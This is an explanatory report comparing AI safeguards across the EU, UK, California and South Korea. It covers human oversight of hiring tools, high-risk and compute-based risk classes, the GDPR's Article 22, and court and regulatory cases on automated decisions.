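# What governments need to compare about AI safeguards, from human oversight to incident reports

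## Why governments compare AI safeguards

AI safeguards are measures that governments and companies use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Common ones are human oversight, risk classification, testing, documentation and incident reporting. The European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the US state of California all have some of these in law. Their laws use many of the same terms but attach different duties to them. Governments compare safeguards to find these differences and to learn whether they can rely on tests, records and reports from abroad.

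### One hiring tool, three laws

Suppose a company in Canada builds a tool that screens job applications. Candidates answer questions online, and the tool scores their answers using weights the employer has chosen, then marks each candidate green, amber or red. Three employers buy it, one in the United Kingdom, one in California and one in South Korea. All three have the same line in their handbooks: "A human checks the result."

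The tool is invented, but employers commonly use tools in this way. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes such a process in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), in which high scorers may go on to an interview and the employer may reject candidates below a set score before any recruiter looks at them. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's March 2026 report on recruitment, includes a case with the same three colours. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice starts with the green candidates, gets to some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person without meaningful human involvement.

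Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations may use automated decisions, which the earlier law largely prohibited, if they apply certain safeguards and let people challenge the outcome, the law firm Kingsley Napley explains. A British employer that trusts a handbook wrongly saying that a person decides has no reason to put those safeguards in place. This mistake seems to be common. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and most of them thought that their tools only supported decisions. *Recruitment rewired*, the summary of the findings, concludes that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. Because the employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, the finding is good evidence that the confusion exists but not a reliable measure of how often it occurs.

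California's rules on automated decision-making technology are similar. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations* notes that the rules cover a tool when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. An employer that adds adequate human review therefore falls outside the rules, as Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* points out. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so glancing at a red mark is hardly enough. A recruiter who reads each candidate's answers and CV before deciding would probably pass in California, and would pass in the UK, where the ICO gives almost exactly this example of meaningful involvement.

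The same recruiter's care may not be enough to meet the law's requirements in South Korea. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts duties on businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Shin & Kim gives recruitment as an example. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* lists what such a business must have: risk management, a plan for explaining the system's results, protection for users, human management and supervision of the AI, and documents confirming these measures. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the supervision requirement as a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. If a recruitment tool counts as high-impact, the business that offers it needs a way for people to supervise the system, and an employer's careful review of individual candidates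 does not meet that need.

A human can therefore check the result in all three offices, but with different legal effects. If the check is done well, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to the British and Californian employers. In South Korea, the main duty can still apply.

### Who builds, who uses, and where the person stands

Part of the difficulty is that the laws apply to different companies. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system from its deployer. According to the summary in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Under these definitions, the Canadian company is the provider and the three employers are deployers.

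English accounts of the Korean law also use the word "deployer", but for a different party. In Shin & Kim's summary, a deployer is a person who provides AI products or services using AI that a developer has supplied. If the Canadian company had built its tool on another firm's model, it would be the deployer in this sense, while an employer that only screens its own applicants does not seem to fit the description. A crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another, would be wrong if it treated the two meanings of "deployer" as equivalent.

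The other firm's model would most likely be a general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind chatbots. Such a model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The firm that made it would be a third company in the chain and may never have considered its use in hiring. The Canadian company may know little about how the model came to behave as it does.

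Human oversight is even harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps by using tools and taking actions themselves. An agent version of the hiring tool might search for candidates, write to them, test them and book the interviews. By the time a manager checks the result, the agent may have passed over many people whose names the manager never sees.

A human in the loop must act before each decision by such a system takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch, and they suggest testing which one a person is by asking whether the process would still produce a decision without them. A manager is a gate if rejection letters go out only when the manager clicks, and a switch if they go out at midnight unless the manager objects. If the manager falls ill, every rejection stops under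 the first arrangement and none stops under the second, yet an older scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss puts the two on neighbouring levels, as if they differed only in degree.

On this account, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine. So if no rejection goes out without a click from the manager in the ICO's case, the manager is in the loop, yet the red rejections are still solely automated. "Human in the loop" describes a person's position in a process. Baum and Laux hold that the right position is typically necessary for meeting a legal requirement but never enough on its own, because the person also needs ability, information and authority. A government that reads "human in the loop" in a foreign company's file therefore learns where in the process a person is involved, but very little about what that person does.

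Laws place people at three points.

Safeguards that apply before a decision takes effect are meant to give a person real influence over the individual case. The British and Californian tests are of this kind, as is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop.

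While an AI system runs, someone must be able to monitor it, correct or override its output, and stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires this kind of human oversight for high-risk systems, the Act's class of uses with strict duties, and the Korean supervision duty looks closest to it. This work differs from reviewing individual files. If the hiring tool marked down nearly everyone with a gap in their employment, a person who looked at a month of scores together would notice, but a manager who reviewed candidates one at a time could easily miss it. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 therefore requires a structurally different kind of involvement from Article 22, although lawyers often conflate the two. An employer in the EU could satisfy one article and fail the other, even if the same person handled both.

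Human review takes place after an automated decision, when a person reconsiders it at the request of someone it affects. For example, a rejected job candidate might write to explain what the tool got wrong, and someone with the power to reverse the rejection would reconsider it. UK law's safeguards for automated decisions allow for such a challenge. Review can come too late in hiring, because the job may have gone to someone else by the time the candidate's letter arrives. The *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), from the Global Privacy Assembly, the international body of data protection regulators, states more generally that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if recourse comes only after a person has felt the decision's effects.

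The resolution also shows that the terms are not settled. It distinguishes human oversight, which runs throughout the decision-making process, from human review, which comes afterwards, but then treats review as part of oversight. It calls a decision fully automated when "meaningful human oversight" is missing, while the UK statute uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement". A regulator who searched foreign laws for "oversight" would find that some use it for all three points and others only for the middle one.

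### Minimal viable interoperability

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. On the second day, Costa Rica's minister co-chaired *Thematic discussion 3*, on safe AI and the compatibility of national approaches, and proposed a list of practical work called "minimal viable interoperability". Interoperability here means that different legal systems can use each other's terms, documents and evidence without having the same rules. The minister complained that the world has enough AI principles but lacks a common way to prove that anyone is carrying them out.

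The list has five items for the period before the next Dialogue in 2027: shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, incident reporting that works across borders, and methods for evaluating AI in many languages. Governments would also prepare for mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's tests, audits or certificates as sufficient.

Other speakers in the session gave reasons for several of the items. On terminology, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said that trying to match the requirements of different frameworks automatically, with an AI model, was harder than the company expected. On his reading, "transparency" in an ISO standard meant that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it meant sufficient evidence, including system logs. The requirements had the same general intent but involved different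 work. Ahmed concluded that a shared glossary is not enough and that a comparison has to go two or three levels down, to the individual controls. The hiring example supports this, since everyone in it agrees that a human should check.

An adviser to the government of the United Arab Emirates observed that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk". The same model can be high-risk in one country, lightly regulated in another and require a filing with the government in a third. The adviser also pointed out that countries have no shared system for reporting incidents, so when an AI system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no dependable way to learn from the failure before it recurs.

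The minister included evaluation in many languages alongside these legal matters because models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text, and tests cover only a fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Good results for the hiring tool on English applications are weak evidence of how it handles Korean ones. A Korean authority that accepted the English test report would still lack a test of the tool in Korean.

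Mutual recognition has to come last, because a certificate is only useful abroad if officials there understand its terms the same way the auditor did. Suppose a British auditor watches recruiters read files and certifies that a hiring tool is "under human oversight". A Korean official might take that phrase to mean that there is a mechanism for supervising the system, which the auditor never examined.

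That is the main reason to put human oversight beside the items on the Costa Rican list, which does not name it. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* reports that the Dialogue's organisers had placed oversight in a different session, with human rights, transparency and accountability. Oversight and the listed items depend on each other, though the division is understandable. In the UK and California, what a person does with a tool's output determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply, so regulators there cannot describe the tool's legal position without describing that person's role. Oversight also produces the kind of evidence the list covers. The Global Privacy Assembly recommends that overseers document their decisions, especially when they reject the AI's output, and that organisations describe oversight in their impact assessments and test overseers by inserting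 deliberately wrong decisions to see who notices. The resulting records, assessments and test results would be useful to a foreign regulator who knew what the overseer's task had been.

That knowledge is currently hard to get. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that notions of human oversight lack a common foundation, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Official descriptions of oversight also differ. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the United Nations session *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights* that oversight requires an identified person with authority, competence, time, independence, and the power to alter and even stop a system. The ICO's short test for involvement mentions authority,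 discretion and competence. It doesn't mention time, although the regulator raises concerns elsewhere in the same chapter about managers who face a high volume of applications. A manager with one afternoon to review 400 candidates could meet the wording of the ICO's test and still fall well short of Türk's requirements.

Data protection regulators have begun to work toward a common understanding of meaningful oversight, which the members of the Global Privacy Assembly resolved to promote. Canada's privacy commissioner submitted the resolution with thirteen co-sponsors, including authorities from Argentina, France, Hong Kong and South Korea. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained.

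Governments can continue comparing safeguards at the UN Global Dialogue, which drew delegations from 163 countries in July. The next meeting will be in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Smaller forums include the G7, the Global Privacy Assembly, and the OECD, whose AI principles Japan used for its own AI law.

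## Risk classes: which systems a safeguard applies to

Most AI laws reserve their strictest safeguards for certain classes of system. An employer that wants to know what oversight its hiring tool needs must first find out whether the tool is in one of these classes. Lawmakers define the classes mainly by what people use a system for, such as hiring or lending, or by the underlying model, usually by how much computing power went into training it. The same product can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

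### Classes drawn by use

Article 6 of the EU's AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The product safety route covers AI that is itself a product under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. An example is AI in a surgical robot. The other route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers only specific uses within each area, so not every system used in these areas is high-risk. In employment, for example, the list includes software that scores candidates but not software that advertises a company as a pleasant place to work.

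A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission reads these rules and apply them to dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft also predates a July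 change in the law, which narrowed the definition of "safety component" to leave out AI that only serves purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that human oversight under Article 14 is a duty that follows from being in the class. Its examples of high-risk systems include a tool that scores applicants' answers in an online assessment and ranks them for interview, which is almost exactly the invented Canadian tool. In another example, recruiters can override the rankings, but the system is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. The careful review that exempts a British or Californian employer from the rules on automated decisions does not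 change the tool's class in the EU.

A provider can still exempt a system on the Annex III list through a filter in Article 6(3), if the system does one of four kinds of limited work:

- a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or checking a bar membership number against the official register;
- improving the result of finished human work, for instance by flagging contradictions in it;
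- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

The Commission reads all four narrowly. Software that files visa documents under "identity" or "itinerary" can be exempt, but not if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because that judges the case. Human involvement matters here only as evidence to help a provider show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system only improves finished work. Adding a human sign-off to a scoring tool does not make the scoring preparatory.

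The filter never applies to a system that profiles people. The AI Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Predicting who will do a job well is profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily. The exception also protects people other than job applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for unusual hiring decisions. The filter would normally exempt such a system, but this one also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it stays high-risk.

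Providers apply the filter themselves. They must write down their reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify it and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Splitting a product into harmless-looking parts does not exempt it if the parts' joint output materially influences a decision about someone, because the Commission then assesses them as one system. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

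None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

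The delay also means more systems may escape the duties. A system already on the market when the duties for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. If the Canadian company started selling its tool in the EU in November 2027 and never changed the design, employers could still buy it in 2029 without the high-risk duties applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

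South Korea also defines its "high-impact" class by use. A system belongs to the class only if it can seriously affect people and works in an area listed in the AI Basic Act. One listed area is evaluations with a large effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening. How serious the effect must be is harder to judge. An analysis from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, found the definition still unclear after the government's September 2025 draft decree, which left much of the decision to the Ministry of Science and ICT. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that a public agency has since issued practical guidelines on high-impact AI, published on 22 January 2026. South Korea's class is already in force, ahead of the EU's more detailed one.

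### Classes drawn by model

A general-purpose model has no single use, which makes a list of uses a poor way to decide whether the model itself needs safeguards. Several laws count its training compute instead, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that went into training it. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text in the training data.

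Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which brings extra duties, including testing the model and managing its risks. A provider can argue that a model above this threshold does not belong in the class, and the Commission can add a model below it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. South Korea also has a class based on compute, separate from its high-impact class. Cooley reports that AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations count as "high-performance AI", whose operators may have to manage risks across the system's life cycle and report the results to the ministry.

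Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it against the developer's records. It is a weaker measure of danger because better data and training methods can make a model more capable with the same number of operations. Over time, models as capable as those a fixed threshold originally covered will fall below it.

The US federal government has chosen a different test, based on a model's cyber capabilities. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which creates a class of "covered frontier models". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, federal agencies had until 1 August to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what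 level makes a model "covered", with a leading role for the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The framework, which includes a government review before release, is voluntary, and Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly than counting operations, at least for cyberattacks. But because the tests are classified, a foreign regulator cannot independently determine whether a model is covered. It also can't assume that a model without a designation is safe for other uses, such as giving medical advice or judging job applicants.

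### Three hard cases

The table applies these schemes to three cases. The model in the last row is invented. It has 400 billion parameters, and its developer used about 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train it on 40 trillion tokens.

| Case | EU high-risk class | South Korea's high-impact class | Compute thresholds | US covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot used to rank job applicants | Yes, unless its provider has clearly and consistently excluded such uses; the employer may then become the provider | Hiring is a listed area, but the employer may not owe the duties | Depends on the model behind the chatbot | Depends on the model's cyber capabilities |
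| A credit score sold to banks | Yes, for loans and other essential services to individuals | Probably, since loan screening is a listed example | Far below all of them | Almost certainly not |
| A model just below 10^26 operations | Only through the systems built on it | Only through the systems built on it | Above the EU's; below those of California, New York and South Korea | Depends on the classified tests |

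Suppose a recruiter pastes fifty CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten. Although the provider did not build the chatbot for hiring, the Commission would look at how the provider presents it. If the provider's materials offer the chatbot for almost any purpose and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and it is high-risk. Forbidding use for hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows recruiters using the product. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers explicitly market general-purpose products for human resources and recruitment, so this reading could bring many chatbots into the high-risk class.

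If the provider has excluded hiring everywhere, responsibility probably moves to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must normally help by providing documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores a clear exclusion could therefore have a provider's duties for a model it didn't build and cannot inspect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle when ordinary use amounts to a change of purpose.

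In South Korea, an employer that only screens its own applicants probably owes no duties, whether it uses a chatbot or the Canadian tool. The chatbot's provider could owe them, but that depends on how the ministry's guidelines classify a general product that one customer uses to rank applicants. The compute thresholds and the American cyber tests don't protect the applicants, because using a model to rank CVs doesn't change the compute used to train it or its ability to hack.

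A credit agency uses an AI system to turn people's income and payment history into a credit score, which it sells to banks. The banks may never see the system. The Commission's draft explicitly classes such a system as high-risk even when one company runs it and another decides on the loan. The filter cannot exempt the system, because scoring someone's creditworthiness is profiling.

Small changes to a credit-scoring product can take it out of the high-risk class. A score based only on a company's business data is outside the class. A system that only sets the price of credit is also outside, unless it also assesses the borrower in one integrated process. A system meant mainly to detect fraud is outside even if a bank later uses its output to judge creditworthiness. Scores intended only for premium credit cards or holiday loans are outside because the Commission does not consider these essential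 services, but the provider would have to prove that the score has no other intended use. A foreign supervisor that reads "credit scoring: high-risk" in an EU document would need to know which of these products the document describes.

The arrangement also separates oversight of the system from the decision about the customer. The agency deploys the scoring system, so the AI Act's oversight duties for deployers fall on it, while the bank's loan officer receives only the score.

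Compute thresholds are far too high to cover this case. If a scoring model has 10,000 parameters and trains ten times over on ten million records, the same rough formula, counting each record as a token, gives 6 × 10^12 operations. That is less than a trillionth of the EU threshold, yet a wrong score can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage.

**A model just below the threshold.** At 9.6 × 10^25 operations, the invented model is at almost ten times the EU threshold but 4 per cent below California's. The EU presumes that it poses systemic risk, while California, New York and South Korea leave it out of their compute classes. The difference comes from the thresholds, not the model's behaviour. The model may not stay below California's threshold, because the state also counts compute spent on later fine-tuning and other significant changes. If those added 5 per cent, the total would be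 1.008 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. A regulator who relies on a developer's statement that a model is below the threshold should therefore ask when the compute was calculated and what the calculation included.

In the US, the same model could be covered if it did well enough on the cyber tests, while a much larger model that did badly might not be. Even if a model fell outside every model-based class, a hiring tool built on it would not be exempt from the EU's high-risk class.

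### Common classes or national ones

Some governments, including Costa Rica's, want risk classifications to be comparable across countries. One argument for this is that a company selling in five countries now has to classify its product five times. Different classes also make evidence harder to compare. If South Korea reported ten failures of high-impact AI and the EU reported thirty failures of high-risk AI, the figures would not show which had the safer systems, because the two categories cover different systems.

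The EU accepted a version of this argument for its own members. An Annex III classification has the same effect in every member state, and the Omnibus cites the risk of divergent interpretations as a reason to have guidance and standards ready before the duties start. But the member states share a legislature that wrote the list and a court that can settle disputes about it, while South Korea, California and the EU share neither.

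A risk class reflects what a country has decided to protect and how much it will ask of companies. For example, IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government put industrial promotion so far ahead that the law's regulatory side became largely symbolic. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) records Korean civil society groups calling the planned regulation "virtually non-existent" while industry warned that it would hurt competitiveness. The American order reflects another priority, cybersecurity without compulsory licences. The EU's list includes AI that prices life or health insurance for individuals, but not AI that prices car insurance.

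These are political decisions, and a shared glossary would not remove them. That is a convincing argument against a single worldwide list, but a much weaker one against sharing the facts on which each country bases its classification. In the three cases, many of the disagreements arise because countries measure different things or put the duty on different companies. Regulators can describe both differences without agreeing on what deserves protection.

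A provider that claims an exemption under the EU's filter must document the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition of the filter applies, and why the system does not profile people. A Korean official could use that document as a starting point for applying the Korean test, if they also had the model's training compute and knew who runs the system and who acts on its output. The official would still need to check the assessment, because providers write these about their own products. For covered frontier models, the US would have to share at least the result of its tests, because the threshold is secret.

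## When a person's involvement makes a decision human

Letting a recruiter override a hiring tool's rankings does not take the tool out of the EU's high-risk class, but the recruiter's involvement can change which data protection rules apply. The EU and the UK have special rules for significant decisions that an organisation makes about someone solely by automated means, and California has similar rules under another name. These rules do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, and each law has its own test for meaningful involvement.

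### What an organisation gains by claiming involvement

The EU is where organisations have most to gain from showing that a person took a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with three exceptions. As Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. An organisation that can show that a person took the decision needs no exception and does not have to provide these safeguards, although the rest of the GDPR still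 applies.

Organisations in the UK have less to gain from claiming that a person decides, because they may now automate most decisions if they provide safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations* quotes the ICO's description of the change, from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A stricter rule still applies to decisions based on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity, so an employer whose tool processes applicants' health information has more reason than most to claim that a person decides.

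Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the UK safeguards do not apply when human involvement is meaningful, even if AI materially influences the outcome. Suppose software rejects one applicant automatically, while a recruiter reads another applicant's file and then follows the software's advice to reject. The first applicant has a right to information about the decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the outcome. The second has none of these rights, although the software may have influenced the outcome just as much. If the decision-maker is a public authority, it still owes the ordinary duties of administrative law, including the Tameside duty, named after a 1976 case, to make reasonable inquiries before deciding.

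A threshold makes sense because software contributes to most decisions in a modern office, and few people would want a formal right of challenge every time a manager looked up a figure in a spreadsheet. But it is far easier to claim human involvement than to provide it. A recruiter who spends five minutes reading each of 2,000 job applications needs about 167 hours, more than four working weeks, while one who only clicks "approve" on each, at one second a click, needs 33 minutes. Both leave 2,000 approvals with a recruiter's name on them, so the legal tests have to depend on what the recruiter did.

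### Article 22 and the score that was itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling someone's contract is a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of decisions with similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and e-recruiting decisions made without human intervention.

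The GDPR does not define "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, interpreted the term in guidelines it adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision remains subject to Article 22.

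This test depends on knowing which decision the employee is reviewing. The EU's Court of Justice had to settle that question in its SCHUFA ruling (case C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

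The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank would not be able to. As Rijo notes, the ruling brought credit agencies as well as lenders under Article 22. The Court left the German court to determine whether national law validly authorised such scoring.

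Under SCHUFA, it also matters how far the final outcome depends on the score, a factor the Working Party's guidelines do not include. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants fall below a bank's preferred score and its loan officers refuse 980 of them. If each officer were competent, had full authority and read every file, the bank would have a good argument that its refusals were human decisions. The agency's score could still be an automated decision because the refusals follow it so closely, so adding a careful reviewer at the bank would not necessarily solve the agency's problem.

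The Court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on the score. Relying on it in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, but it is less clear whether departing from it a third of the time would be. British courts may take the ruling into account but are not bound by it, because it came after the UK left the EU. A company that sells scores in both markets could therefore be making automated decisions under EU law while its position under UK law is unsettled.

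### Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human involvement was real in a case that several drivers brought against Uber. The company had deactivated their accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said a specialist team in Kraków investigated such signals, and two team members had to agree before it permanently deactivated an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021. On 4 April 2023 the appeal court disagreed and held that the decisions were solely automated.

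The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge, and nobody from the company had spoken to the drivers before it deactivated them. The finding was based on what Uber could prove, and does not establish that the Kraków team was careless. An organisation that relies on human involvement in an EU court should therefore expect to describe who the reviewers are, what they do and what they examined, even if two of them agreed on the decision.

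In a newer Uber case, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked with the AP on the case, explains that the AP counted the deactivations as automated because no human intervened at all. The case therefore offers little guidance on how much involvement is enough.

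Uber strongly disputes the fine and says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that there is no final court decision.

The AP's 2025 tool on meaningful human intervention is more useful for borderline cases. It gives organisations questions to work through, grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The last three groups matter because a competent employee with full authority can still have little influence if the screen shows only a score, or if they have to clear a long queue under time pressure. The tool is not legally binding. Foreign readers could easily mistake it for guidance on human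 review, because its title uses "intervention", the GDPR's word for the help a person can request after an automated decision.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The new text would say that an organisation may take solely automated decisions if it meets one of the existing conditions. It would also make the contract exception easier to use, by letting a company rely on it even if a person could have taken the decision. Under the Working Party's guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive alternative.

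EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group, objected to replacing a prohibition that has limited exceptions. The member states seem to have agreed, at least about the wording. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, restores the phrase that a person has "the right not to be subject to" such a decision. The phrase matters because the Court of Justice in SCHUFA read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. But the May text keeps much of the Commission's practical change. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, states that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could also take it.

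The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Article 22 has not changed in the meantime.

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the May text defines "solely", so the existing tests of involvement would remain. But the amendment could make organisations need them less often, because a company that can easily justify an automated decision under the contract exception has less reason to pretend that a person made it.

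### The UK statute and the ICO's draft

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of the GDPR's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", a definition the GDPR lacks. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling. Article 22B contains the restrictions on special category data, and Article 22C contains the safeguards. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when involvement does or does not count as meaningful, so they could change the threshold without a new Act.

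The statute does not explain what makes involvement meaningful. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March, does. It expects the person to:

- review the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
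- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

A recruiter may have the authority to disagree with the tool but not the ability, because the software has no way to move a candidate marked red forward. If the software has a button for doing so but company policy is never to press it, the recruiter has the ability but lacks the authority.

The training criterion is the most demanding. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* observes that the draft puts more emphasis than before on the capacity of the person involved. Many recruiters will know that green means a high score, but fewer will know how the tool weighs different answers or for which groups of applicants it makes more mistakes.

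The person has to meet the criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. If recruiters choose a tool's weights in January and the tool uses them to reject someone in June, the employer cannot argue that the recruiters were involved in that decision because they chose the weights.

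The person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while someone can still change it. The draft uses "must" for this requirement, a word the ICO normally reserves for legal requirements, but "should" for the five criteria and for keeping a record of the person's involvement. An organisation might therefore argue that it can satisfy the statute in some other way, but that would be risky because the ICO enforces the law.

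In one of the ICO's examples, surprisingly little review counts as meaningful involvement. An employer's clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO does not mention the manager asking the employee for an explanation. A bank's system that sets credit limits in real time does not meet the standard, because no one reviews an individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome.

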